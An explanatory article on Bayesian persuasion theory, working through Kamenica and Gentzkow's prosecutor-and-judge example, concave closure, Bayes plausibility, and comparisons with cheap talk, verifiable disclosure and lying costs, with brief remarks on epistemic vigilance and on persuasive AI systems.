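# Bayesian persuasion: how a sender who knows a receiver's beliefs can steer even a fully rational receiver

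## Rational belief, interested advice and the idea of vigilance

Bayesian persuasion is a model in economic theory of how one party, the sender, can influence the decision of another, the receiver, by choosing what evidence she will see. The sender wants her to take a particular action, but may not pay her, threaten her or lie to her. She looks at the evidence, revises her beliefs and acts, making no mistakes in reasoning. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model its name and general form, and other economists have since applied it to school grades, bank stress tests, medical research and police patrols. The model describes interested advice, the kind a litigator, a lobbyist or a salesman gives. It would apply equally to an AI system that held a detailed model of the person consulting it.

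### Beliefs, thresholds and signals

Suppose a woman is thinking of buying a used car. The car is either sound or faulty, and she does not know which. That unknown fact is the state. From what she has seen of cars of this age and price, she puts the probability that it is sound at 0.4, and this figure is her prior. She has a garage inspect the car. The garage's inspection passes 90 percent of sound cars and, being a quick one, also 30 percent of faulty cars. Her car passes. Bayes' rule gives the probability she should now hold, her posterior:

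P(sound | pass) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67

Of 100 cars like this one, 40 are sound and 60 are faulty. The garage passes 36 of the sound cars and 18 of the faulty ones, so 36 of the 54 cars that pass are sound. If her car had failed, her belief that it was sound would have fallen to about 0.09, since only 4 of the 46 cars that fail are sound.

Before the inspection, then, she expects to end at 0.67 with probability 0.54 and at 0.09 with probability 0.46. The average of these outcomes, weighted by probability, is 0.4, which is where she started. The same is true of any evidence and any rational person, because if she expected an inspection to raise her confidence on average, she would already have reason to be more confident.

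Whether she buys at a given belief depends on what she stands to gain or lose. Suppose a sound car is worth £2,000 more to her than the price, and a faulty one £3,000 less. If p is the probability that the car is sound, buying pays on average when 2,000 × p is at least 3,000 × (1 − p), so her threshold is p = 0.6. In general, the threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain. Her prior of 0.4 is below the threshold, and a pass raises her belief above it. Changes in her belief that stay below 0.6 don't affect her decision, so she doesn't buy at 0.09 or at 0.55.

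The theory depends on distinguishing the signal from the message. The signal is the whole inspection rule, here "pass 90 percent of sound cars and 30 percent of faulty ones". The message is the single outcome she sees, the word "pass". If a stricter garage passed 90 percent of sound cars but only 10 percent of faulty ones, a pass would raise her belief that the car is sound to 0.86. If a garage passed every car, a pass would leave her belief at 0.4. A receiver who does not know the signal therefore cannot tell how much the message should change her belief.

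In the model, the receiver knows how the sender's message is generated. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) sets out the order of moves. The sender first chooses a signal, which is a rule for generating messages depending on the state, and the receiver sees his choice. Chance then determines the state, and the rule generates a message. The receiver reads it, updates her beliefs and acts. The sender cannot change the rule or alter the message once it is generated, a restriction economists call commitment. Some papers call the signal an "experiment", "information structure" or "data-generating process", but the distinction between signal and message is the same.

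Signals can take forms other than tests, such as a school's grading policy. The policy for mapping ability onto grades is the signal, each student's grade is a message, and employers are the receivers. Kamenica also describes the economist Edward Lazear's model of speed traps, in which the police are the sender and drivers are the receivers. The state is whether a policeman is waiting on a given mile of road, the message is which mile the driver is on, and the signal is how predictably the police choose their spots. Drivers also have a threshold. A driver who gains V from speeding over a mile, and would pay a fine of K if caught, slows down once the chance of a policeman there reaches V/K.

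### What listeners check

The buyer in the example treats the garage as a neutral source of information, but most advice comes from people with purposes of their own, and most listeners know this. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argued that humans have "a suite of cognitive mechanisms" that guard against the risk that others will misinform them, by accident or on purpose. They call this guarding epistemic vigilance, and they contrast it with blind trust but consider it compatible with ordinary trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people stroll among strangers without anxiety but keep an eye on where others are heading, and look harder when someone lurches.

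Listeners can be vigilant about the source or the content. According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable source must be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it and does not assert things she doesn't believe. Trust can vary by topic and occasion. One might rely on Joan's word about Japanese prints, they suggest, but less so when she is selling one. Checking content means comparing it with what one already believes. If Lucy says that Gil is 22, and the listener thought Gil was a doctor, then either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor, because medical training takes years. They think this check takes little extra effort, since a listener has to recall the relevant beliefs anyway to understand the remark.

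Psychologists dispute how much of this happens unprompted. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about the meaning of supposed Hopi words ("A Monishna is a star"), each followed by the label TRUE or FALSE, and distracted some of them while the label was on view. The distracted participants tended to remember false statements as true, which Gilbert took as a sign that people accept first and examine later. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what the words meant. They cite later experiments in which automatic acceptance disappeared when the falsity of a statement would have mattered to the reader, as with a claim that someone is a good father. They also cite evidence that children can predict by the age of four that a dishonest informant will say false things. But even trained adults do badly at spotting a liar from his manner, so motive,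 track record and content are more useful things to check.

Sperber and colleagues observe that other people are, on the whole, mistaken no more often than we are, so a listener worried only about honest error might do well enough by believing everyone. Listeners need to be vigilant because speakers' interests can differ from theirs. A listener hopes to learn something true and relevant, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in her, and the message that does this best may be false. If listeners believed everything, speakers would benefit from deceiving them whenever interests diverged, and the losses could equal or exceed what listeners gain from communication, leaving them little reason to listen. Since people do communicate constantly, Sperber and colleagues argue that they must calibrate their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average. Vigilance also reduces the number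 of situations in which dishonesty is worth trying.

This is an inference from the survival of communication, and its authors describe several of their assumptions as rather speculative. The argument is about misinformation, so it does not guarantee protection against a speaker who says only true things but chooses which ones to say.

Sperber and colleagues come close to describing that case. They note that if a listener judges claims by their fit with her own beliefs, a speaker who knows those beliefs can use them to get past her vigilance. In their example, Andy doubts that their friend Steve has a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he has one, but expects Andy to disagree if she says so, so she remarks instead that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. The remark is true, Andy can confirm it, and he draws the conclusion himself. Sperber and colleagues rightly regard this as an ordinary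 and mostly healthy part of argument, but Barbara has still chosen her evidence for its likely effect on Andy.

### The puzzle

Andy is an ordinary listener who has overlooked something. The theory of Bayesian persuasion starts with a much more capable listener, who applies Bayes' rule without error. She knows what the sender wants, that he designed the evidence to get it, and how he designed it. The message she sees is always the true outcome. The question is whether he can still get her to act as he wishes more often than she would have without him.

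There are decent reasons to expect that a sender can't steer a fully rational receiver. She will allow for his motive when she reads what he shows her. He also cannot raise her belief on average, because any messages that raise her confidence must be balanced by others that lower it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can often steer a fully rational receiver. Bayes' rule requires her possible posteriors to average to her prior, but the sender controls how widely they spread. He cares about her belief only because it determines her action, and when she acts on a threshold, her action changes only when her belief crosses it. In the paper's leading example, a prosecutor raises a rational judge's conviction rate merely by choosing which investigation to run, although the law makes him report everything it finds. The sender gains nothing if the receiver would take his preferred action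 anyway, or if his payoff rises linearly with her belief.

Steering the receiver in this way does not, on average, leave her worse off than she would have been with no evidence. She could always ignore the message and do what she had planned, so if she follows it, she expects to do at least as well. But she may well do worse than she would have done with a fuller inquiry, which the sender did not want to conduct.

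It is also unclear what vigilance, in Sperber and colleagues' sense, could catch here. The source is competent and says nothing false, and the content coheres with the receiver's beliefs, since she computed her posterior from them. Real listeners are seldom so well placed. They may not know what rule produced the message, and the sender is often free to hide a bad result. Vigilance can help a great deal with both problems.

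### How economists arrived at the idea

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion dates from the 1960s. From 1966 to 1968 the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of economists to study the game theory of disarmament. Among them were Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who, as Kamenica recounts, took up the worry that American tactics at arms control conferences might reveal to the Russians what the American arsenal contained. They modelled two players who repeat the same game forever, where only one knows which of two possible games it is and the other has to infer it from his moves. Economists now use their method to study persuasion, though for decades it was little used outside the theory of repeated games. Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, wrote that to their knowledge no economist had explored influence through control of public information.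 In their model, any evidence the leader gathers becomes public at once, and he can only choose when to stop gathering it, as a committee chairman does when he ends a discussion and calls the vote. They stress that refusing to look for information, unlike refusing to share it, reveals nothing. Brocas and Carrillo (2007), in *Influence through ignorance*, published the idea in a journal. Rayo and Segal (2010), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, studied a sender whose offers vary both in their profit to him and in their relevance to the receiver. He typically does best by lumping relevant, less profitable offers ("baits") together with profitable, less relevant ones ("switches"), so that she accepts them all. Brocas and Carrillo had limited their leader to repeated draws of one fixed kind of evidence, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow let the sender choose any signal. Kamenica thinks that making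 the design of information an explicit step in the model set off the research that followed.

### Kinds of evidence

A proof establishes what a sender can achieve against a receiver who meets the assumptions, but not whether anyone meets them. Laboratory experiments can test this. An experimenter can announce the prior, set the payoffs and display the signal, so the correct response is known in advance and any departure from it must come from the participants. The setting is artificial, however, because hardly anyone outside a laboratory learns the exact odds that govern a piece of evidence.

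Simulations replace the sender, the receiver or both with programmed reasoners or language models. Researchers can run them thousands of times and change one thing at a time, such as how much the sender knows about the receiver. The results describe the simulated reasoners, so applying them to people requires a separate comparison with human behaviour.

Trials that randomly assign people to talk with a persuasive AI system can measure whether the conversation changed a belief or a choice. On their own, they do not show whether the system did this by selecting evidence, by giving a large number of arguments or by saying false things. Records of ordinary conversations with AI systems show what people ask and what replies they get outside experiments, but they are weak evidence of cause because they lack a comparison group.

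A fully rational receiver does not lose on average by seeing a sender's evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore conclude that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, those receivers may not be fully rational.

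## How a prosecutor gets 60 percent convictions from a rational judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow set their leading example in a criminal court. The sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The state is whether the defendant is guilty, and both start with a prior of 0.3 that he is. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 for either mistake, so her threshold for convicting is a 0.5 probability of guilt. The prosecutor gets 1 when the judge convicts and 0 when she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

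The prosecutor's only choice is how to investigate: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. He makes this choice without knowing whether the defendant is guilty, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. If he doesn't investigate, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3 and she acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts only the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants. A partly informative investigation can get him convictions in 60 percent of cases.

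### Using up the judge's confidence

Suppose there are 100 such defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent, and each investigation produces either message g, which incriminates the defendant, or message i, which clears him. The conclusive investigation produces g for the 30 guilty defendants and no one else, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt after seeing g is 1. She needs only 0.5 to convict, so the prosecutor can order a cruder investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and some innocent ones. For example, if the culprit left a footprint, the prosecutor could ask for the defendant's shoe size but not the wear on his soles. Every guilty defendant would match, but so would many innocent ones.

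*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) works through a first step of this kind, in which the investigation incriminates ten innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones. The guilty share of the incriminated group falls to three-quarters, but the judge's best action is still to convict, so the prosecutor gains by incriminating more than ten innocent defendants.

| Innocent defendants who get g | All defendants who get g | Judge's posterior after g | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
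|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1.00 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.75 | 40 | 90 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.60 | 50 | 80 |
| 30 | 60 | 0.50 | 60 | 70 |
| 31 | 61 | 0.49 | 0 | 70 |
| 70 | 100 | 0.30 | 0 | 70 |

Each extra innocent defendant adds one conviction until the incriminated group holds as many innocent people as guilty ones. With one more, the judge's posterior after g slips under 0.5 and she acquits all 100. So the prosecutor's best investigation catches 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, or three in seven:

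P(g | guilty) = 1, P(g | innocent) = 3/7

P(i | guilty) = 0, P(i | innocent) = 4/7

Bayes' rule then gives the judge's belief after each message. After i she is certain of innocence, because no guilty defendant ever gets i. After g her belief is

P(guilty | g) = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

and she convicts. She knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent, she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she convicts 60 percent of them anyway.

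At a belief of exactly 0.5, the judge is indifferent between the verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. The result doesn't depend on this assumption. If his investigation grouped 29 innocent defendants with the 30 guilty ones, instead of 30, her belief about each of them would be 30/59, slightly above 0.5. She would then strictly prefer to convict, and he would still get 59 convictions. With a finer test, he could get as close to 60 percent as he liked. If she acquitted at exactly 0.5, he would have no best investigation, because he could always find a slightly better one. This is why, Kamenica notes, she must break the tie his way in any equilibrium where she is indifferent.

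Other parts of the set-up are less restrictive than they look. Hardly any real investigation could reveal the whole truth, but Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that one can define the state as the result of the most informative investigation available. The prosecutor then chooses how much to blur that result. He also has no reason to seek more evidence after seeing the first outcome. After i, the judge is certain the defendant is innocent, and no further evidence would change her mind. After g, she is about to convict, so a further test could only change her decision to an acquittal.

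### What the judge gains

With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone and gets 70 of 100 verdicts right. With full evidence, she gets all 100 right. Under the prosecutor's signal, she convicts all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones and acquits the other 40, so she again gets 70 right. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) shows that, in general, her expected payoff under the prosecutor's best signal is 1 minus the prior probability of guilt, the same as with no evidence.

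So the judge neither gains nor loses by listening. When she sees i, she acquits, as she would have done anyway. When she sees g, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so she would do just as well to ignore it.

The judge makes 30 errors with or without the prosecutor's signal, but without it 30 guilty people go free, and with it 30 innocent people go to prison. The judge's payoffs treat these errors as equally bad, and the model gives the defendants no payoffs. A judge who thought a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would have a threshold of 0.9. The prosecutor could then get only about 3 innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty, for 33 convictions. This judge would also gain nothing from the signal, since the harm of those few wrongful convictions, at nine times the weight, cancels the good of convicting the 30 guilty.

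### Bayes plausibility

The judge's posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, which averages to 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors Bayes plausible when it averages to the prior. Any rational receiver's posteriors must be Bayes plausible, as the car buyer's were. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse in their Proposition 1. For any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces exactly that distribution, so Bayes plausibility is the only limit on what a sender can do to the receiver's beliefs.

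The proof is a recipe for the signal. Assign one message to each posterior on the list. Then, in each state, send the message with probability

P(message | state) = (posterior of the state after the message) × (probability of the message) / (prior of the state)

For the judge, this gives P(g | guilty) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 and P(g | innocent) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7. The probability of the clearing message is 0 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0 if the defendant is guilty and 1 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 4/7 if the defendant is innocent. These four probabilities define the investigation described above.

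The recipe always works because, for any state, the numerators of the message probabilities add up to that state's average posterior, which Bayes plausibility makes equal to the prior. Dividing by the prior gives a total of 1, as required. Applying Bayes' rule to the signal then cancels the prior and leaves the posterior used to construct the signal.

The prosecutor can lead the judge to any set of beliefs whose average, weighted by probability, is her prior of 0.3. For example, he could have her end at either 0.2 or 0.8, and she would reach 0.8 one time in six. He could not have her end at either 0.4 or 0.9, because both are above 0.3. Game theorists call this result the splitting lemma, and *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) attributes it to Aumann and Maschler. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) also credits them with the splitting technique, and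 credits Kamenica and Gentzkow with the formulation in which the sender commits to a signal in advance.

Proposition 1 also implies that the sender needs only a few messages. Suppose an investigation had five possible outcomes, and three of them led the judge to convict. The prosecutor could merge those three into the single message "convict" without changing any verdict, because an action that is best at each of several beliefs is also best at their average. Every signal is therefore equivalent to one that recommends an action, and it is in the receiver's interest to follow the recommendation. In the 2009 version of their paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender's best signal never needs to lead to more different actions than there are states, so two messages are enough when there are two states.

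### The concave closure

Once the prosecutor's problem is treated as choosing posteriors instead of investigations, it can be shown on a graph, with the judge's posterior on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. His payoff is 0 at every posterior below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the graph is a single step. An investigation with two messages corresponds to two points on this graph, one on each side of the prior. If a straight line joins those points, the line's height at the prior is his average payoff.

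With full information, the judge's posterior is either 0 or 1. The line joining those two points on the step has a height of 0.3 at the prior of 0.3, so the judge convicts 30 percent of the time. Posteriors of 0.2 and 0.5 raise the conviction rate to one-third. Posteriors of 0 and 0.5 raise it to 60 percent, which is the maximum because no line between two points on the step passes higher over 0.3.

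The concave closure is the result of doing this for every prior and always taking the highest line. It is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the payoff. For the prosecutor, it equals twice the prior up to a prior of 0.5, and 1 from there on. He can get 20 percent convictions at a prior of 0.1 and 80 percent at 0.4. At 0.49, provided he has the prior right, he can get 98 percent from a judge who would otherwise acquit everyone.

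The prosecutor can't get more than 60 percent. His payoff is 0 when the judge's posterior probability of guilt is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher, so it is never more than twice her posterior. Her posteriors average to the prior, 0.3, whatever he does, so his average payoff is at most 0.6. He reaches that maximum only if his payoff always equals twice her posterior, which happens only when the posterior is 0 or 0.5.

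*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) extends this argument to general state spaces and interprets the line as a set of prices, one for each state. In the trial, the price is 2 for a guilty defendant and 0 for an innocent one. A guilty defendant is worth two convictions to the prosecutor because his guilt makes it possible to convict one innocent defendant as well.

One can draw this picture only for two or three states. The theorem holds for more, but finding the best signal takes a lot of work. Kamenica reports that Dughmi and Xu proved that computing the sender's best payoff is extremely hard in general. They also found a fast way to get close to it if the receiver accepts very small losses.

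### When a sender gains

A sender gains from persuasion exactly when the concave closure lies above his payoff at the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow's Proposition 2 gives conditions that one can check without drawing the closure. The sender can gain only if there is some information he would share, meaning some belief such that, if he privately held it, he would rather the receiver acted on it than on her prior. He is sure to gain if, in addition, the receiver prefers her current action by enough that a small change of belief would not alter it. When she has a finite number of actions to choose from, this second condition holds for almost every prior.

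The proof relies on the judge strictly preferring to acquit at her prior of 0.3, so a small change in her belief doesn't change her decision. Suppose the prosecutor's evidence moves her belief in guilt to either 0.5, where she convicts, or 0.29, where she still acquits. The two beliefs must average to the prior, so she reaches 0.5 about 5 percent of the time. The prosecutor gains those convictions and loses nothing at 0.29, because the judge would have acquitted anyway. Lowering the 0.29 to 0 raises the conviction rate from 5 percent to 60 percent.

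If the receiver adjusts her action smoothly to her belief, the sender has no threshold to exploit and may gain nothing. If their interests are exactly opposed, so that whatever helps her hurts him by the same amount, he can never gain, because better information never makes her worse off.

If the sender's payoff is convex in the receiver's belief, every line between two points of its graph lies on or above the graph, so spreading her beliefs out can only help him and full disclosure is best. If the payoff is concave, he does best to disclose nothing, because spreading her beliefs out can only hurt him. Most payoffs are neither. Dworczak and Kolotilin derive an exact test for when full disclosure is best: at every belief, the sender must do at least as well on average by revealing the state as by leaving the receiver's belief unchanged. The prosecutor's problem fails this test at a belief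 of 0.5, where the judge is certain to convict if she learns nothing more but convicts only half the time if she learns the truth.

In a second example, from the 2009 version, telling everything does worse than telling nothing. A university wants the best research it can get from an assistant professor, and it decides how frank to be in her midterm review. She is of type 1 or type 2, and nobody knows which. The quality of her research is her effort, between 0 and 1, multiplied by her type. Tenure requires a quality of 1.5, so she can get it only if she is type 2 and her effort is at least 0.75. Her payoff is the recognition she gets for her research, which equals its quality if she gets tenure and is zero otherwise, minus the square of her effort. If her belief that she is type 2 is below 3/8, she doesn't work at all. From 3/8 to 3/4 her effort is 0.75, and above that it equals her belief.

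Suppose the prior is 0.5. With no review, the professor's effort is 0.75 and the expected quality is 1.125. With a fully frank review, she learns half the time that she is type 1 and stops working, so the expected quality falls to 1. The best review for the sender leaves her certain that she is type 2 one time in five. The rest of the time it leaves her belief at exactly 3/8, where she is just willing to keep working. This raises the expected quality to about 1.23. Unlike the judge, the professor gains slightly from the sender's signal. Her expected payoff is 0.2, compared with about 0.19 with no review, but a fully frank review would give her 0.5.

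### Certainty and indifference

The judge is certain that the defendant is innocent when she acquits, but she is indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts. Both facts follow from the prosecutor's interest in convictions, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that they hold well beyond the courtroom.

The prosecutor's best investigation never clears a guilty man. If it did, he could change it so that this man got the signal g instead. That would add a conviction and make g stronger evidence of guilt, so the judge would be at least as willing to convict the others who got g. Proposition 4 extends this result to any action that the sender likes least in every state. If his best signal ever leads the receiver to take that action, she has ruled out every state in which another action would have been at least as good for her.

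If the judge strictly preferred to convict on seeing g, the prosecutor could send g for a few more innocent defendants and she would still convict, so his signal would not yet be optimal. Proposition 5 covers the general case, under a technical assumption that rules out coincidental ties in the sender's own preferences. If the sender gains from persuasion and the receiver has finitely many actions, then whenever his best signal leaves her uncertain, she is indifferent between two of those actions.

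The same reasoning applies to the used-car buyer if the seller can choose the garage. Her prior that the car is sound was 0.4, and she buys if her belief reaches 0.6. The seller's best inspection passes every sound car and four in nine of the faulty ones. Two-thirds of cars pass, and a pass raises the buyer's belief to exactly 0.6, so she buys. Her expected gain is zero, because the £800 she expects to gain from sound cars is cancelled by the £800 she expects to lose on faulty ones. The quick inspection by her own garage was worth £180 to her on average, although it missed some sound cars, and a perfect one would have been worth £800. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same in their model of advertising, where the firm's best policy takes all of the consumer's surplus. They remark that a car salesman might benefit from frankly telling some buyers not to buy a given car, because this makes the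 remaining customers more willing to pay.

A receiver can't easily spot such a sender from the unfavourable messages, because those are entirely reliable. If the seller's garage fails a car, the car is always faulty. Only the favourable message is unreliable, because some faulty cars also pass.

### Closer interests and less information

Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a sender who can commit may tell a receiver either more or less as their interests come closer, whereas the usual finding in models without commitment is that he tells her more. They count preferences as more aligned if the receiver still does what the sender thinks best wherever she did before, and perhaps in further cases. Greater alignment in this sense never hurts the sender, but it may lead him to provide less evidence because the receiver needs less convincing.

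The prosecutor gets more convictions from a judge with a lower threshold. If she convicts at 0.4 instead of 0.5, her preferences are closer to his, and he can incriminate 45 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty, for 75 convictions. The signal g then raises her belief only to 0.4. If she convicts at 0.3, he needn't investigate at all, because she convicts everybody on the prior. If her threshold is 0.9, he would run a nearly conclusive investigation.

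Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example shows the opposite effect. A lobbying group commissions a study to influence a politician, who chooses a policy a between 0 and 1 and wants it to match the socially best policy ω, which is the state. The group's own favourite policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed point greater than 1 and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the group wants policy to follow the facts. Each side loses the square of the distance between the actual policy and its favourite. The politician therefore sets the policy at her average estimate of ω, call it m. When one writes out the group's payoff in terms of m and drops everything whose average no study can change, what remains is

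(2α − 1) × m²

This is convex when α is above one-half, so the group commissions a fully revealing study, and concave when α is below one-half, so the group commissions none. At exactly one-half, the group is indifferent.

The fixed point ω* doesn't affect which study the group prefers, however extreme it is. Suppose ω is 0 or 1 with equal probability, α is 0.8 and ω* is 2. The group's average loss is 0.10 if the politician learns the truth and 0.25 if she learns nothing. If ω* is 10, the losses are 3.62 and 3.77, so her learning the truth still reduces the loss by 0.15. By Bayes plausibility, no study can shift the politician's average policy, even though the group wants it higher. A study can affect only how closely policy tracks the facts, and the group's interest in that depends on α. If α is 0.2 and ω* is 2, the group's average loss is 1.60 if she learns the truth and 1.45 if she learns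 nothing.

In this example the group pays for a fully revealing study or for none. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that, in contrast, industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. They suggest three explanations: the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyists may be free to distort results afterwards, or the real payoffs may differ from those in the example. Slanted studies alone are not evidence against the theory, since the prosecutor's investigation is slanted too.

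Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, asked which changes in a sender's payoff lead him to choose a more informative signal when the payoff depends only on the receiver's average estimate of the state. Roughly, the payoff has to become more convex in her estimate, which ensures that he won't choose a strictly less informative signal, whatever the prior. Ensuring that he chooses a more informative one takes a further condition on the payoff's shape, which they call demanding, unless there are in effect only two states. Aligning the sender's interests more closely with the receiver's doesn't automatically make his payoff more convex in this way, but Curello and Sinander give a simple condition under which it does.

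### What "without lying" means

In the 2009 version of their paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow call an arrangement "honest" if it binds the sender to report his result, and they describe it with the courtroom formula of the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. The sender must report what the investigation finds, but he can choose which investigation to run. If the prosecutor reports that the defendant's shoe size matches the footprint, the report is true of all 60 defendants who get it, including the 30 who were never at the scene.

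If g means "this man is guilty," it is false half the time it is sent. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) uses this reading and describes a fully committed sender as one who lies. Calling g a lie makes no difference to the judge, because she knows how often an innocent man gets g and allows for it.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019) defines a lie as a message with an accepted meaning that the speaker believes to be false, and deception as sending a message that leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than another message would have. A person can therefore deceive without lying. But Sobel's sender knows the state and then picks a message, whereas the prosecutor doesn't know whether the man is guilty and can't choose the message once the tests are under way.

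A school with a coarse grading policy comes closer to Sobel's case, because it may know that a student is weak when it gives her the same grade as a strong one. The grade isn't false, but a lower one would have given employers a more accurate view of her. If the school had chosen her grade freely, the grade would be deceptive under Sobel's definition. Under a published policy, employers know which students share the grade, and their estimate is right for the group though wrong for her. The judge's belief is accurate in the same way, because half of the defendants she considers 50 percent likely to be guilty are guilty.

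## The same sender without commitment: cheap talk, disclosure and weak institutions

The prosecutor's best investigation clears 40 innocent men, all of whom he would rather have convicted. If he could change the messages after seeing the test results, he would turn every i into a g, and the judge knows this. She can trust g only because he gave up that power when he announced the investigation. Economists had been studying senders who keep this power for almost three decades before Kamenica and Gentzkow wrote. Applying those earlier models to the trial shows how much of the 60 percent conviction rate comes from commitment.

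### A prosecutor who can say anything

Suppose the prosecutor already knows whether each defendant is guilty and can tell the judge whatever he likes. He faces no penalty for lying, she can't check what he says, and he isn't bound by any earlier announcement. Economists call this cheap talk. The prior probability of guilt is still 0.3, and the judge still convicts when she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5.

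If she convicted more often after "guilty" than after "innocent", he would say "guilty" about everyone, and she would learn nothing from the word. The same argument covers any set of messages. He will use only the messages that give him the best chance of a conviction, so every message he sends must give the same chance. But her beliefs after those messages average to 0.3, so at least one message leaves her at 0.3 or below, where she acquits for certain. The chance of conviction must therefore be zero after every message he sends, and the judge ignores the prosecutor and acquits all 100 defendants. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) gives this as the game's only equilibrium outcome, where an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone.

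The judge loses nothing by acquitting everyone, since she still gets 70 verdicts right, the same as under the prosecutor's best investigation. He loses all 60 convictions, including the 30 he could have had by telling the truth. When he says that a guilty man is guilty, she has no reason to believe him, because he would have said the same of an innocent man.

### A prosecutor who can hide evidence but not forge it

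Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, divides most theoretical studies of direct communication into cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. Work on verifiable disclosure began with papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, and assumes that the sender may withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose the prosecutor holds conclusive evidence about each defendant and can either show it or stay silent. When the defendant is innocent, showing the evidence guarantees an acquittal, so the prosecutor does at least as well by staying silent. The silent cases then include all 70 innocent defendants and at most 30 guilty ones, so the judge's belief in guilt after silence is never above 0.3, and she acquits. The prosecutor can win a conviction only by showing his evidence against the guilty, which he does every time. The judge therefore convicts the 30 guilty defendants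 and no one else.

With more than two possible states, the truth comes out in stages. For example, five sellers might have used cars worth £1,000, £2,000, £3,000, £4,000 and £5,000. Each has a certificate proving his car's value and can choose whether to show it. If all five kept quiet, a buyer would offer the average, £3,000, so the owners of the two best cars would do better to show their certificates. The remaining three cars are worth £2,000 on average, so the owner of the £3,000 car now wants to show his. The last two average £1,500, so the owner of the £2,000 car shows his too, and the buyer can infer that the remaining car is worth £1,000. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if the buyer knows that every seller has a certificate. If some sellers might have none, silence no longer proves that a car is bad, and the owner of a poor car can keep quiet without revealing its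 value.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the commitment result doesn't depend on forcing the prosecutor to report bad news, although unravelling might suggest that it does. They consider a sender who chooses his investigation in public, sees the result in private and may then conceal some or all of it, as long as whatever he does report is verifiable. The equilibrium outcomes are the same as when he must report everything. In the trial, the prosecutor still gets 60 convictions, because the judge knows that he has run the shoe-size test and infers that there was no match if he doesn't produce one.

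A prosecutor who starts out with proof of each man's guilt or innocence gets only 30 convictions. The judge infers that a man is innocent if the prosecutor stays silent about him, so the prosecutor can't pool 30 innocent men with the guilty. The committed prosecutor could pool them because he had publicly arranged in advance not to find out which of the men with matching shoes were innocent.

| Rule | What the prosecutor may do | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
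|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Say anything, unchecked | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Verifiable disclosure | Show conclusive evidence or stay silent | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Commitment | Choose the investigation, then report its result | 60 | 30 | 70 |

Of the three rules, only verifiable disclosure helps the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other communication rule would give the sender more than commitment does. So 60 is the most the prosecutor can get with this judge and this prior, even without commitment.

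*Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) models the cases between cheap talk and commitment. The sender bears a cost for deception, defined as leaving the receiver with a different belief from the one the proper message would have produced. The cost rises with the distance between the two beliefs, so a lie that nobody believes has no cost. In an example with a prior of one-third, the sender's payoff is zero when deception has no cost, one-third when the cost equals the distance, and two-thirds when the cost is infinite.

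The same arithmetic applies to the trial, with c as the penalty per unit of distance. If c is 1 and the judge takes g as proof of guilt, sending g for a man who should have got i wins one conviction and carries a penalty of 1. The prosecutor therefore has no reason to do it, and he gets 30 convictions by telling the truth. If c is 1.5, a belief of two-thirds after g is enough to deter him, and he gets 45. If c is 2, he can bring her belief after g down to 0.5 and get the full 60. If c is below 1, the judge has to acquit some of the men who get g to make the false message less tempting, and the prosecutor's convictions fall in proportion to c.

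### Biased advisers and vague advice

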